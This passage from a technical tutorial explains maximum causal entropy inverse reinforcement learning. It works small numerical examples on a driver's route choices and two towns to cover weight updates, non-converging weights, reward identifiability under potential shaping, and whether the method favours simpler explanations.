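The algorithm updates w using the gradient of g. Changing w affects Λ directly, because w multiplies μ(π) − μ̂, and indirectly, by changing the best policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order because the policy already maximises Λ. The gradient is therefore μ(π) − μ̂, and the algorithm moves w in the opposite direction.

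Suppose a detour takes 5 minutes longer than the direct road, and a driver chooses it on 2 trips out of 10. The only feature is extra minutes, and its observed average is 1 per trip. For a weight w, the policy takes the detour with probability exp(5w) / (1 + exp(5w)). At w = 0 this probability is one half, so the expected extra time is 2.5 minutes. The observed average minus the expected one is −1.5, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weight to −0.15.

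| Updates | Weight per minute | Probability of detour | Expected extra minutes | Observed minus expected | Average log probability of the driver's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −1.50 | −0.693 |
| 1 | −0.150 | 0.32 | 1.60 | −0.60 | −0.537 |
| 2 | −0.210 | 0.26 | 1.29 | −0.29 | −0.510 |
| 3 | −0.240 | 0.23 | 1.16 | −0.16 | −0.503 |
| Solution | −0.277 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.500 |

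In this small case, we can also solve for the weight directly. The policy matches the driver when exp(5w) = 0.2/0.8, so w = −(log 4)/5, or about −0.28 per minute.

With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the first update would overshoot to −1.5, where the policy takes the detour about once in 1,800 trips, and the next update would have to reverse most of that change. In *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Heim (2019) suggests choosing the step size by testing on withheld data and shrinking the step as the algorithm runs.

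The two passes involve more calculation when a trip has several choices and chance events. Suppose the direct road has a level crossing that is closed a quarter of the time. At a closed crossing, the driver can wait, which adds 4 minutes, or turn back, which adds 6. With the weight still at −0.277, the backward pass gives the closed crossing a soft value of log( exp(−1.11) + exp(−1.66) ), or −0.66. The direct road's Q is a quarter of that, −0.16, and the detour's is −1.39, so the policy takes the detour with probability 0.23. In the forward pass, the driver meets a closed crossing on 19 percent of trips, and the expected extra time is 2.05 minutes. If the observed average is still 1 minute, the next update makes the weight more negative.

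At a closed crossing, this policy waits with probability 0.64, even if the demonstrations include no closed crossings, because the weight for minutes applies there as well as at the first junction. Heim's claim that the learned policy should give every action the same probability in a state the demonstrations never reach is therefore not true in general when states share features. To find where the policy relies on evidence from other states, a user has to check which states the demonstrations cover.

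### The same answer by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. It leads to the same algorithm. Let L(w) be the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions on a trip under the soft policy:

L(w) = E[ Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ ( Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) ) ]

The expectation here is over the demonstrations. We replace each Q by w · φ plus the expected soft value of the next state. If the transitions in the demonstrations follow the environment's probabilities, that expected value is, on average, the soft value of the state the demonstrator reached next. Every soft value except the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel, leaving

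L(w) = w · μ̂ − E[ V₁(s₁) ]

Soft value iteration also gives the largest value of Λ for a given w, which is the dual function g(w) = E[ V₁(s₁) ] − w · μ̂. Therefore L(w) = −g(w), and maximising the likelihood minimises the dual function. In the detour example, the highest average log probability is −0.500, the negative of the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, measured in natural logarithms.

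With a discount factor below one, the proof needs a likelihood that gives later actions less weight. Gleave and Toyer note that this weighted likelihood is not a proper probability distribution over trajectories.

The likelihood also makes sense for a reward function that is not linear in its parameters, such as a neural network r_θ(s, a). The user runs soft value iteration with r_θ in place of w · φ, and the gradient becomes

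E[ Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] over the demonstrations − E[ Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] under the policy

where ∇r_θ lists how much the reward changes with each parameter. At a solution, the two expectations agree, but the quantities being matched depend on θ. For example, if the reward for a trip of m minutes is −m^θ, the statistic to match is m^θ log m, which nobody can calculate from the trips until θ is known. The user can no longer describe the result as the most random policy that agrees with statistics chosen in advance. What remains is a statistical fit that takes the soft policy as a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The likelihood may also have several local maxima. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge the loss of the entropy justification but report that non-linear rewards still seem to work well in practice.

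Kernel methods allow more flexible rewards. They use a similarity function between situations to define a very long, possibly infinite, list of features, and the reward remains linear in those features. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) still selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's features.

### Weights that never settle

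Suppose the driver never takes the detour in the recorded trips. The observed average is 0, but the soft policy takes the detour with positive probability at any finite weight. Observed minus expected is therefore always negative, so the weight keeps falling towards minus infinity. With steps of size 0.1, the weight is about −1.56 after 1,000 updates and −2.95 after a million. If the driver always takes the detour, the weight grows towards plus infinity.

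This failure is easy to miss because the expected extra time after 1,000 updates is only 0.002 minutes, so a program that stops when the totals nearly match will report success. A stricter stopping rule would reveal the problem by giving a noticeably more negative weight. The reported weight of −1.56 depends mostly on when the program stopped, although it is fair to conclude that the driver avoids the detour.

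With a small sample, there may be no finite weights that match the data, even when the driver sometimes takes the detour. A driver who takes it one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of not taking it in ten trips. A habit can have the same effect. If an observer records minutes and motorway use for the commuter who takes the main road every day, only a policy that always takes the main road matches both, and no finite weights produce such a policy.

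Ziebart and colleagues list two conditions for their solution to hold exactly. Some policy must be able to meet the constraints, and the solution must give every action a positive probability. The missing detour violates the second condition. They suggest requiring the totals to match only within a small margin, which has the same effect as penalizing large weights.

The first condition can fail by chance. Suppose a shortcut is jammed half the time. The driver takes it on 4 trips out of 10 and meets a jam on only 1 of those 4. The observer records an average of 0.4 shortcut uses and 0.1 jams per trip. Under any policy, the expected number of jams is half the expected shortcut use, so no policy can match both averages.

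If the user runs the algorithm anyway, the policy settles on taking the shortcut 36 percent of the time. The mismatches stay at 0.04 for shortcut use and −0.08 for jams. With steps of size 0.1, every update adds 0.004 to the shortcut weight and subtracts 0.008 from the jam weight. After 10,000 updates, the weights have moved by about +40 and −80. Three lucky trips produced these large weights, even though they appear to describe a driver who loves the shortcut and hates jams. The warning signs are a mismatch that stops shrinking and weights that keep changing at a constant rate.

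The likelihood of the driver's actions avoids this problem because it depends only on how often the driver chose the shortcut. It is highest when the policy takes the shortcut 40 percent of the time. The two calculations give different results because the equivalence proof assumed that the recorded transitions follow the environment's probabilities. Gleave and Toyer point out that a finite sample may not follow them, although the approximation is reasonable for a large sample.

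The user can correct the mismatch by replacing the recorded number of jams with the number expected under the dynamics given the driver's choices, which is half of 0.4, or 0.2. More generally, Ziebart and colleagues recommend computing the observed and expected totals with the same model of the environment. The difference matters for current work such as *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which defines its objective as the likelihood of the demonstrated actions but optimises it by matching sampled features.

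### A hovering helicopter and a faulty car

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) tested the causal entropy model on imperfect demonstrations. They added noise to the actions of a controller designed to hover a simulated helicopter and recorded five trajectories of 100 time steps each. The helicopter's cost function was quadratic, meaning it depended on squares and products of quantities such as the distance from the hovering point. The model therefore matched the averages of these squares and products.

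The researchers compared the causal entropy model with maximum margin planning, one of the baselines from the taxi experiment. They computed the optimal controller for each learned cost function and evaluated it under the true cost function. Maximum margin planning did poorly because, the researchers explained, no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the same features as the noisy demonstrations. The controller from the causal entropy model always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

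The improvement arises because, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the soft policy is the optimal controller plus random noise. The soft policy matches the demonstrations' average cost, and removing its noise can only lower that cost. This reasoning does not extend to driving. With a weight of −0.28 per minute, the optimal policy never takes the detour, and whether that improves on the driver's behaviour depends on why the driver took it. The experiment also favoured the causal entropy model, because the demonstrations came from an optimal controller with added noise and the assumed form of the cost was correct.

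Another experiment simulated a mechanic diagnosing a car that would not start. The mechanic could test a component or repair it. Each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration, and the model had to learn how the mechanic weighed them. The mechanic could not see the faults directly, so the model based each prediction on the history of actions and test results and averaged over the possible faults.

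The comparison model predicted the mechanic's actions only from how often they had occurred before. The causal entropy model predicted better throughout, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon reached the lowest level that the mechanic's randomness allowed. This is good evidence that a model of goals needs less data than a table of frequencies. However, the researchers gave the causal entropy model the correct probabilities for every fault, which the frequency model did not use. They also generated the mechanic's choices by adding random noise to the value of each action and picking the highest, which is close to how the soft policy models behaviour, so a real mechanic with unusual habits would be a harder test.

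### Scaling the computation

Every update of the weights needs a new backward pass. Rawat and Rust put the number of operations in one pass of ordinary value iteration at roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and the soft version needs about as many. For 300,000 road segments with three exits each, that would be about 270 billion operations. Road maps need far fewer because each segment leads to only a few others, so a pass over Pittsburgh covers only about 900,000 transitions.

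Other problems lack this structure. Heim's running example is a ship on a 100 by 100 grid, which has 10,000 states. Adding speed and fuel, with 100 levels each, would raise this to 100 million. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, the user cannot list the states. In such cases, researchers use neural networks to approximate the soft values and the policy, and estimate the expected feature totals from simulated trajectories.

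Many recent methods also avoid solving for the best policy after every reward change by alternating small policy improvements with small reward updates. This is faster, but a reward update of the wrong size can make the fit worse. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, proved a limit on how much the likelihood can fall when the reward changes by a given amount. By choosing each new reward to maximise the resulting lower bound, they guarantee that the likelihood never decreases.

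The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the exact best policy each time, and the steps it allows are usually too small to be useful. The practical version replaces the theoretical limit with one that it adjusts during training, so it only approximates the guarantee. In tests on nine simulated robot and locomotion tasks, each method learned from one expert trajectory per task, or ten for a robot hand turning a pen. The practical version earned the highest average reward in eight of the nine tasks. But on the pen task it scored 254 while the expert scored 1,062, so better optimisation did not make up for scarce demonstrations. It was also among the slowest methods, at 96 to 178 seconds per iteration.

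Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the alternation. They first train a diffusion policy, a neural network that imitates the expert by turning random noise into actions. The network learns how the log probability of an action changes when the action changes slightly. For a soft policy, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and V does not depend on the action, so the log probability and Q have the same slopes with respect to the action.

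From these slopes, the method reconstructs Q up to an unknown constant in each state. It then computes the soft value from Q, estimates the missing constants, and solves the first soft Bellman equation for the reward. On maze, kitchen, pen and block-pushing tasks, training was two to three times faster than with the fastest existing methods in most settings, and the recovered rewards were as good or better. This speed depends on assuming that the expert follows the soft policy exactly. If the expert's action probabilities have a different form, the slopes of the log probability are not the slopes of Q, and the error carries through to the recovered reward.

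## Reading the result: one policy, many rewards

Once the algorithm converges, it returns a policy and a list of reward weights. Only one policy maximizes causal entropy while matching the feature totals, apart from arbitrary choices in unreachable states. However, many other reward functions would produce exactly the same policy.

### The entropy belongs to behaviour

The method maximizes the entropy of a distribution over trajectories, but it is often described as if the distribution were over reward functions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, describes the aim as finding "a distribution over reward functions" with maximum entropy. In the equations that follow, however, the entropy is that of p(τ), the distribution over trajectories. The last equation picks the single list of weights that makes the demonstrations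 most probable, and none of the equations gives a probability to a reward function. Earlier in the chapter, the textbook describes the method as preferring the "least-committal reward function", but the method keeps the behaviour, not the reward function, as non-committal as possible.

Suppose the policy sends a driver to town B with probability 0.73. This is how often the driver chooses B, but someone who expects a distribution over rewards might read it as a 73 percent chance that the driver wants to be there. A thousand more trips would leave the figure near 0.73, whereas the probability of a hypothesis about the driver's wishes would normally move towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulated. Calculating such a probability takes a prior over rewards and Bayes' rule, and the method uses neither.

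Shehab and colleagues more accurately describe the method as selecting a reward by maximum likelihood. This still leaves a choice among the rewards that produce the same policy, because they all have the same likelihood.

### Every reward that fits

The soft Bellman equations show which rewards these are. Substituting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] into log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) gives

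r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities, but never sees the soft value V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V could be any function of the state. For any such function v, define the reward

r_v(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s, a ]

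We can check that this reward produces the policy π by trying v as its soft value function. The definition of Q then gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s). Summing exp( Q(s, a) ) over actions gives exp( v(s) ), because the probabilities sum to one, so v satisfies the soft Bellman equations. These equations have only one solution when γ is below one. Therefore v is the soft value function, and the policy is exp( Q − v ), which equals π.

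The set contains every reward that produces π, because each such reward has its own soft value function, which can serve as v.

Two rewards in this set always differ by a term of the form

γ E[ Φ(s′) | s, a ] − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is a function of the state. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied it in 1999 as a way to make ordinary reinforcement learning faster without changing the optimal policy. It works because the terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the trajectory started and not on any action.

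*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to soft policies. Potential shaping never changes the soft policy, and Cao and colleagues proved that every other change to the reward does. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for continuous states and actions, in which the observer also learns nothing about rewards in places the policy never visits.

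The set is large. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. A Pittsburgh model with a separate reward for every state and action would have 300,000 free numbers. One degree of freedom doesn't matter, since giving every state the same potential only adds a constant to every reward. Researchers therefore consider a reward recovered if they know it up to a constant.

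The assumption of noisy choice removes some of the ambiguity. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits every driver if drivers maximise reward plus entropy, because a constant reward then produces one particular policy. Doubling the rewards also changes the choice probabilities. If choosing B is worth 1 more than choosing A, the driver picks B with probability 0.73, and if it is worth 2 more, with probability 0.88. But this fixes the scale of the rewards only because the method assumes a particular amount of noise. A driver who is twice as noisy and cares twice as much also picks B with probability 0.73.

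### The log of the policy as a reward

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest formula in the set:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is therefore the soft policy for a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities. If a driver chooses B with probability 0.73 and A with probability 0.27, rewards of −0.31 for B and −1.31 for A fit perfectly. If any reward function is allowed, one can be found that perfectly fits any such behaviour, even that of a driver who picks turns from a random table, so a good fit is no evidence that the driver is pursuing a goal.

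Under this reward, the soft value of every state is zero, so an agent has no reason to plan ahead. This remains true in a new environment, because the exponentials of the rewards in each state are the old action probabilities, which still sum to one. The policy therefore stays the same, so using the log-policy reward to predict the driver's behavior in a new city is equivalent to copying the driver's old action probabilities, without any inference about goals. Cao and colleagues argue that many published methods tacitly assume the same short-sighted demonstrator, because they treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

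The formula also depends on which policy is treated as showing no preference. Adamczyk and colleagues measure entropy relative to a reference policy, which in the standard method gives every action the same probability. With a different reference policy π₀, the reward becomes log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ). If π₀ is the driver's own policy, this reward is zero everywhere.

### Two towns and an unreliable road

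A small example shows how much the choice of reward can matter. A driver is always in town A or town B. At each step, the driver chooses "go to A" or "go to B", and choosing the current town means staying. The discount factor is 0.9, and choosing "go to B" earns a reward of 1 from either town.

Both towns offer the same rewards, so they have the same soft value V. Solving V = 0.9V + log(1 + e) gives V = 13.13. The future is worth the same whichever town comes next, so only the immediate reward affects the choice. The driver picks "go to B" with probability e / (1 + e), or 0.73.

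Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A adds 9 to every move that ends in B and subtracts 10 from every move that starts there. From A, "go to A" now earns 0 and "go to B" earns 10. From B, "go to A" earns −10 and "go to B" earns 0. The soft value of B falls by 10, to 3.13, while that of A stays at 13.13. The Q-values in A are therefore 0.9 × 13.13 = 11.82 for "go to A" and 10 + 0.9 × 3.13 = 12.82 for "go to B". In both towns the two Q-values still differ by 1, so the probability of "go to B" is still 0.73.

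Next, suppose the road from A to B becomes unreliable, and half of all attempts to take it leave the driver in A. The table shows the predictions of the three rewards discussed so far and of a fourth, which is 1.11 for each step spent in B, whatever the driver chooses there. All four predict 0.73 in both towns while the road is reliable.

| Reward | In A: go to A | In A: go to B | In B: go to A | In B: go to B | Chance of "go to B" from A, unreliable road | Chance of "go to B" from B, unreliable road |
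|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For choosing "go to B" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The same, shaped | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Log of the policy | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| For being in B | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Under the shaped reward, the soft values become 38.36 in A and 24.61 in B, a difference of 13.75. The advantage of "go to B" in A is 10 − 0.45 × 13.75 = 3.81, which gives a probability of 0.98. In B it is 10 − 0.9 × 13.75 = −2.37, which gives a probability of 0.09. A driver with the shaped reward spends about 35 percent of the time in B, compared with 58 percent for a driver with the original reward.

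The driver leaves B so readily because the shaped reward gives 10 for each attempt to leave A. On the reliable road, every attempt succeeded, and the driver lost 10 by going back to A before trying again. On the unreliable road, a driver who keeps trying makes two attempts on average to reach B and receives 10 for each, which outweighs the loss from returning to A.

The error arises because the table records the reward as a function of the town and the choice alone, so its numbers depend on the old road. Someone who knew the potential could recalculate the shaping for the new road. A successful attempt would still earn 10, but a failed one would earn only the original 1. The average would then be 5.5, and the probability of "go to B" would be 0.73 again. Adamczyk and colleagues' theorem guarantees this for any transition probabilities. However, an observer of the reliable road never sees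 a failed attempt, so they can't tell from the record whether it should earn 1 or 10.

The log-policy reward makes the right prediction for a driver who likes choosing "go to B", because here it equals the first reward minus a constant. It makes the wrong prediction for a driver who likes being in B if someone swaps the two roads, so that "go to B" leads to A. This driver would then choose "go to A", and so reach B, with probability 0.73. The log-policy reward predicts that the driver would keep choosing "go to B" with that probability and end up in A.

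### When the features make the weights unique

If the user fits a short list of feature weights, there may be only one solution. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes when there is more than one. A change to the weights has no effect on the policy when the resulting change in reward is a form of potential shaping or affects only unreachable states. No number of demonstrations in the same environment can distinguish weights that differ by such a change. If the features allow no such change, the weights are unique.

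Net height gain, with descents counted as negative, is an ordinary-looking feature that fails this test. Every route from the same home to the same office has the same total, so any weight on this feature gives the same policy, at least without discounting. The observed and expected totals agree from the start, so the algorithm never changes the weight. If the weight started at a random value, the program would output that value as the driver's attitude to hills. Counting only metres climbed avoids the problem, as long as some routes involve more climbing than others.

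Potential shaping also explains why the weights ran away for the shortcut that was jammed half the time. Without discounting, moving the shortcut weight by +40 and the jam weight by −80 is potential shaping with a potential of 80 in the jam. It adds 40 on average to choosing the shortcut and subtracts 80 when the driver meets the jam. This change does not affect the policy, so nothing stopped the weights from drifting. Villin and colleagues prevent this drift by removing from the calculation the part of the observed totals that cannot affect the policy.

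Unique weights can still describe the wrong reward. In the two towns, an observer whose only feature is choosing "go to B" gets a weight of 1, while an observer whose only feature is being in B gets 1.11. Each weight is unique and fits the behaviour on the reliable road perfectly. But they lead to different predictions for the unreliable road, only because the observers chose different features.

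### Observing a second environment

Seeing how the driver responds to a change of environment can reveal the reward. For each environment, we can write the reward in terms of the policy and an unknown soft value function. If the driver has the same reward in both environments, the two expressions must agree for every state and action. With two towns and two choices, this gives four equations in four unknown soft values.

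Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if these equations determine at least one of the soft value functions up to a constant. They prove that if some reward fits both policies, that reward is then also determined up to a constant. The reliable and unreliable roads form such a pair. If the driver still chooses "go to B" with probability 0.73 from both towns when the road is unreliable, an observer can rule out both the shaped reward and the reward for being in B. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for two experts that is necessary as well as sufficient.

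Policies for two different discount factors can also be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would choose "go to B" on the reliable road with probability 0.73 under the original reward and 0.99 under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the program the exact optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. Each time, it found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

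The test had no sampling error, but real data do. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are poorly conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. For example, if the road to B fails one time in a hundred, the shaped reward predicts "go to B" with probability 0.74 from A and 0.72 from B. Telling these figures apart from 0.73 would take thousands of observed choices. Using two discount factors also requires two people who want exactly the same thing and differ in patience by a known amount. That is hard to check, so changing the roads for one driver seems more practical.

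### Watching the end of a trip

A known deadline gives similar information in a single environment. On the last step, the future no longer matters, so the driver's choice depends only on the immediate rewards. In the two-town example, the original reward gives "go to B" a probability of 0.73 on the last step, while the shaped reward gives it more than 0.999. One step earlier, the choice also depends on how much the driver values being in each town with one step left. The choice probabilities at these two steps together determine the reward up to a constant.

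Kim and colleagues worked out when this is possible in general, assuming deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. The log probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus log Z, so an observer who knows the policy can always work out the total reward of each trajectory up to a shared constant. To work out the reward of each step from these totals, the observer needs trajectories that are varied enough.

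Their condition uses a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. Suppose every node can reach every other. Then, if the deadline is long enough, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above one divides the length of every loop. Checking whether the graph is aperiodic takes time proportional to the number of arrows.

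Suppose a commuter alternates strictly between morning and evening trips. Adding 5 to the reward of every morning trip and subtracting 5 from every evening trip would not change the commuter's choice of route, so the record cannot show whether the commuter prefers mornings. A single option to stay in place for one step creates a loop of length one, which makes the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist studying what a mouse wants should design the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

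Randomness can undo this. Kim and colleagues describe an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, the agent cannot seek it out, so it chooses its actions uniformly, as it would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random environments where the actions give enough control. One sufficient condition is that each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states, along with a condition on loops like the one above. The unreliable road meets this condition.

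Both results require the reward to stay the same over time and the observer to know what the final state is worth to the driver. If that final value is unknown, it can offset a potential added to the reward, so the observer can't detect the potential. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change at every step, which again leaves a function of the state undetermined for each step.

### Assuming that only the state matters

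Another way to shrink the set is to assume that the reward depends on the driver's location, not the driver's choices. Shehab and colleagues note that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning often selects such a reward so that it will carry over to other environments.

In the two-town example, if the choice itself earns nothing, the driver prefers "go to B" only because B has a higher soft value. The log odds of 0.73 against 0.27 are 1, so 0.9 × ( V(B) − V(A) ) = 1, and the soft values differ by 1.11. The formula for the full set then gives B a reward 1.11 higher than A's.

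Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for this to work in larger problems, provided that transitions are deterministic or the actions give enough control. Two states are linked if the driver can reach either of them in one step from the same place by different actions. The observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. An earlier proof for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning used a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues found that the proof did not state precisely how the available actions mattered, and that its result would fail under some readings.

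The assumption that reward depends only on the state is partly testable. Under a state-only reward, the same difference in soft value sets the probability of choosing "go to B" from A and from B, so a driver who chose it with probability 0.73 from A and 0.5 from B could not have such a reward. But the driver who likes choosing "go to B" passes this test without having a state-only reward, and the observer then wrongly infers that the driver likes being in B. On the unreliable road, the observer would therefore predict probabilities of 0.68 from A and 0.82 from B, when the real probability is 0.73 from both.

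### Using the reward somewhere else

This matters to anyone predicting the effect of a change, though not to someone who only wants to imitate the driver on the same roads. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had long been high and varied little. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict what would happen under lower taxes. A reward that fits past purchases perfectly could still lead to a wrong prediction about a new tax, as the shaped reward does for the unreliable road.

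Some recent work estimates one reward in the set as accurately as possible. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by a least-squares rule and proves how close an estimate from limited data will come to it. Users can then work out how much data they need to find that particular reward. Estimating that reward accurately does not make it more likely to be the driver's own, and a perfect estimate of the shaped reward would still fail on the unreliable road.

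Villin and colleagues instead collect demonstrations that reduce the ambiguity. They consider a laboratory that can easily change the environment, such as the friction or mass of the objects a robot handles, but has to pay a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment. Once it has a rough estimate of the weights, it picks the environment where the best policy depends most on what earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and collects the next demonstrations there. An observer who had seen only the reliable road would learn nothing about the potential from more trips on it, so the algorithm would pick the unreliable one.

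After n rounds, the worst loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This rate does not depend on the number of environments, although the guaranteed length of the first phase does. In experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn an equally transferable reward. In any other environment, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the laboratory collects, because the best policy there may depend on part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

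These guarantees assume that the user has the right features and that the expert follows the soft policy with a known amount of noise. If the assumed noise level is wrong, Villin and colleagues' bound has an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum. An observer who does not know how the demonstrator plans is left with a larger set of possibilities, each pairing a reward with a planner.

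Without a second environment, the user has to choose a reward from the set on other grounds, such as how rarely the reward changes. Shehab and colleagues observe that researchers do not generally agree on how to choose. Maximising causal entropy cannot narrow the set, because every reward in it produces the same policy and therefore the same entropy.

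## Testing whether the method prefers simplicity

The method does not distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy, but it might still favour simplicity in the policy it selects or the features it weights. Researchers often describe it in terms that suggest it does. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) described Jaynes's principle as choosing "the least committed" distribution that fits the known constraints. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* calls the selected policy the "least biased explanation of the data", and *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* refers to a "minimally informative prior bias". Snoswell and colleagues apply the word "non-committal" to the reward function itself.

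There are reasons to describe the method as preferring simplicity. The selected policy contains no structure that the constraints do not require. If an observer records only a commuter's average driving time, the policy will not treat Mondays differently from Tuesdays. The maximum entropy distribution is also compact. An arbitrary distribution over 1,000 routes takes 999 numbers to write down, but this one takes one reward weight per feature, so a single number is enough if the only feature is minutes. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) notes that maximum entropy can be interpreted as a form of minimum description length, a method of inference that picks the hypothesis giving the shortest total description of the data. Minimum description length is one way of making Occam's razor precise.

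If the method prefers simplicity, it should detect simple patterns, leave out features that explain nothing, and give the same answer when someone renames the actions. Small examples are enough to check all three.

### A walker who alternates

A walker chooses left or right at each of eight steps and alternates between them, starting with left. An observer records one feature, the number of lefts, which is four.

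Among policies that average four lefts in eight steps, the one with the highest causal entropy is to toss a fair coin at every step, so the reward weight for going left is zero. Every eight-step sequence then has a probability of 1/256, including the walker's and eight lefts in a row. The method cannot use the visible pattern in the walker's sequence because the number of lefts is the same with or without it.

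A simplicity prior applies to the whole sequence of moves. The table shows an example of how many bits it takes to state each hypothesis, and then the moves given that hypothesis. The example assumes a language in which "toss a coin" takes 2 bits and "alternate, starting with left" takes 6.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the moves | Total for 8 steps | Total for 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
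| Toss a coin at every step | 2 | 1 per step | 10 | 82 |
| Alternate, starting with left | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow a written list of moves | 3, plus 1 per step | 0 | 11 | 83 |

After eight steps, the alternating rule is 16 times as probable as the coin, because its total is four bits shorter. This ratio depends on the language. In a language that took 12 bits to state the alternating rule, the coin would still be four times as probable after eight steps. After 80 steps of the same pattern, the alternating rule would be far more probable in either language.

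*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives larger examples of the same contrast. One sequence of 10,000 binary digits repeats 0001 throughout, and a program of 43 characters prints it. Another has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern. The maximum entropy distribution that matches only the number of ones needs about 8,100 bits to encode the first sequence and 7,200 to encode the second. For the first, this is more than 20 times the length of the program, even at eight bits per character. For the second, it is about as short as any description can be, since the proportion of ones is the only regularity.

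The walker's observer can fix the problem by adding a feature, "differs from the last move", and including the last move in the state. The walker changes direction at all seven opportunities. Seven is the highest possible total, so the only way to match it is to change direction every time. Two sequences do this, one starting with left and one with right, and the method gives each a probability of 1/2. The reward weight for changing direction grows without limit, as it did for the driver who always took the detour. If the walker changed direction only 90 percent of the time, the weight would be log 9, or about 2.2.

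The method therefore finds the alternating rule once the observer has supplied the right feature, but it would find an arbitrary rule just as easily. A second walker might follow a list made by tossing coins: left, left, right, left, right, right, left, right. If the only feature is "agrees with this list", the method finds that the walker follows the list. If the only feature for the first walker is "agrees with the alternating list", the calculation is the same at every update, with the same weight and entropy. Entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which sequences have them, so it is unaffected by whether a list has a short description, and any preference for alternation came from the person who chose the features.

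### Features that explain nothing

In the next example, a driver chooses between two equally good roads and does not care which. One road has a red letterbox. The observer includes "passes the letterbox" as a feature and records 100 trips.

The algorithm stops adjusting a weight only when the observed and expected totals are equal. Here that means the policy must pass the letterbox as often, on average, as the driver did. If the driver passed it on 55 trips, the weight is log(55/45), or 0.20. The weight is zero only if the driver passed it on exactly 50 trips, which has a probability of 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, the weight is nonzero, so the inferred reward includes a preference for or against passing letterboxes.

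With more data, the weight gets smaller but is less likely to be exactly zero. With 10,000 trips, the weight is typically about 0.02 in size, and the chance that it is exactly zero falls below 1 percent. If an observer included 20 irrelevant features, each concerning a separate pair of roads, about 18 would have non-zero weights after 100 trips. A reward with 18 irrelevant features is longer than one with none, but the method does not penalize the extra length.

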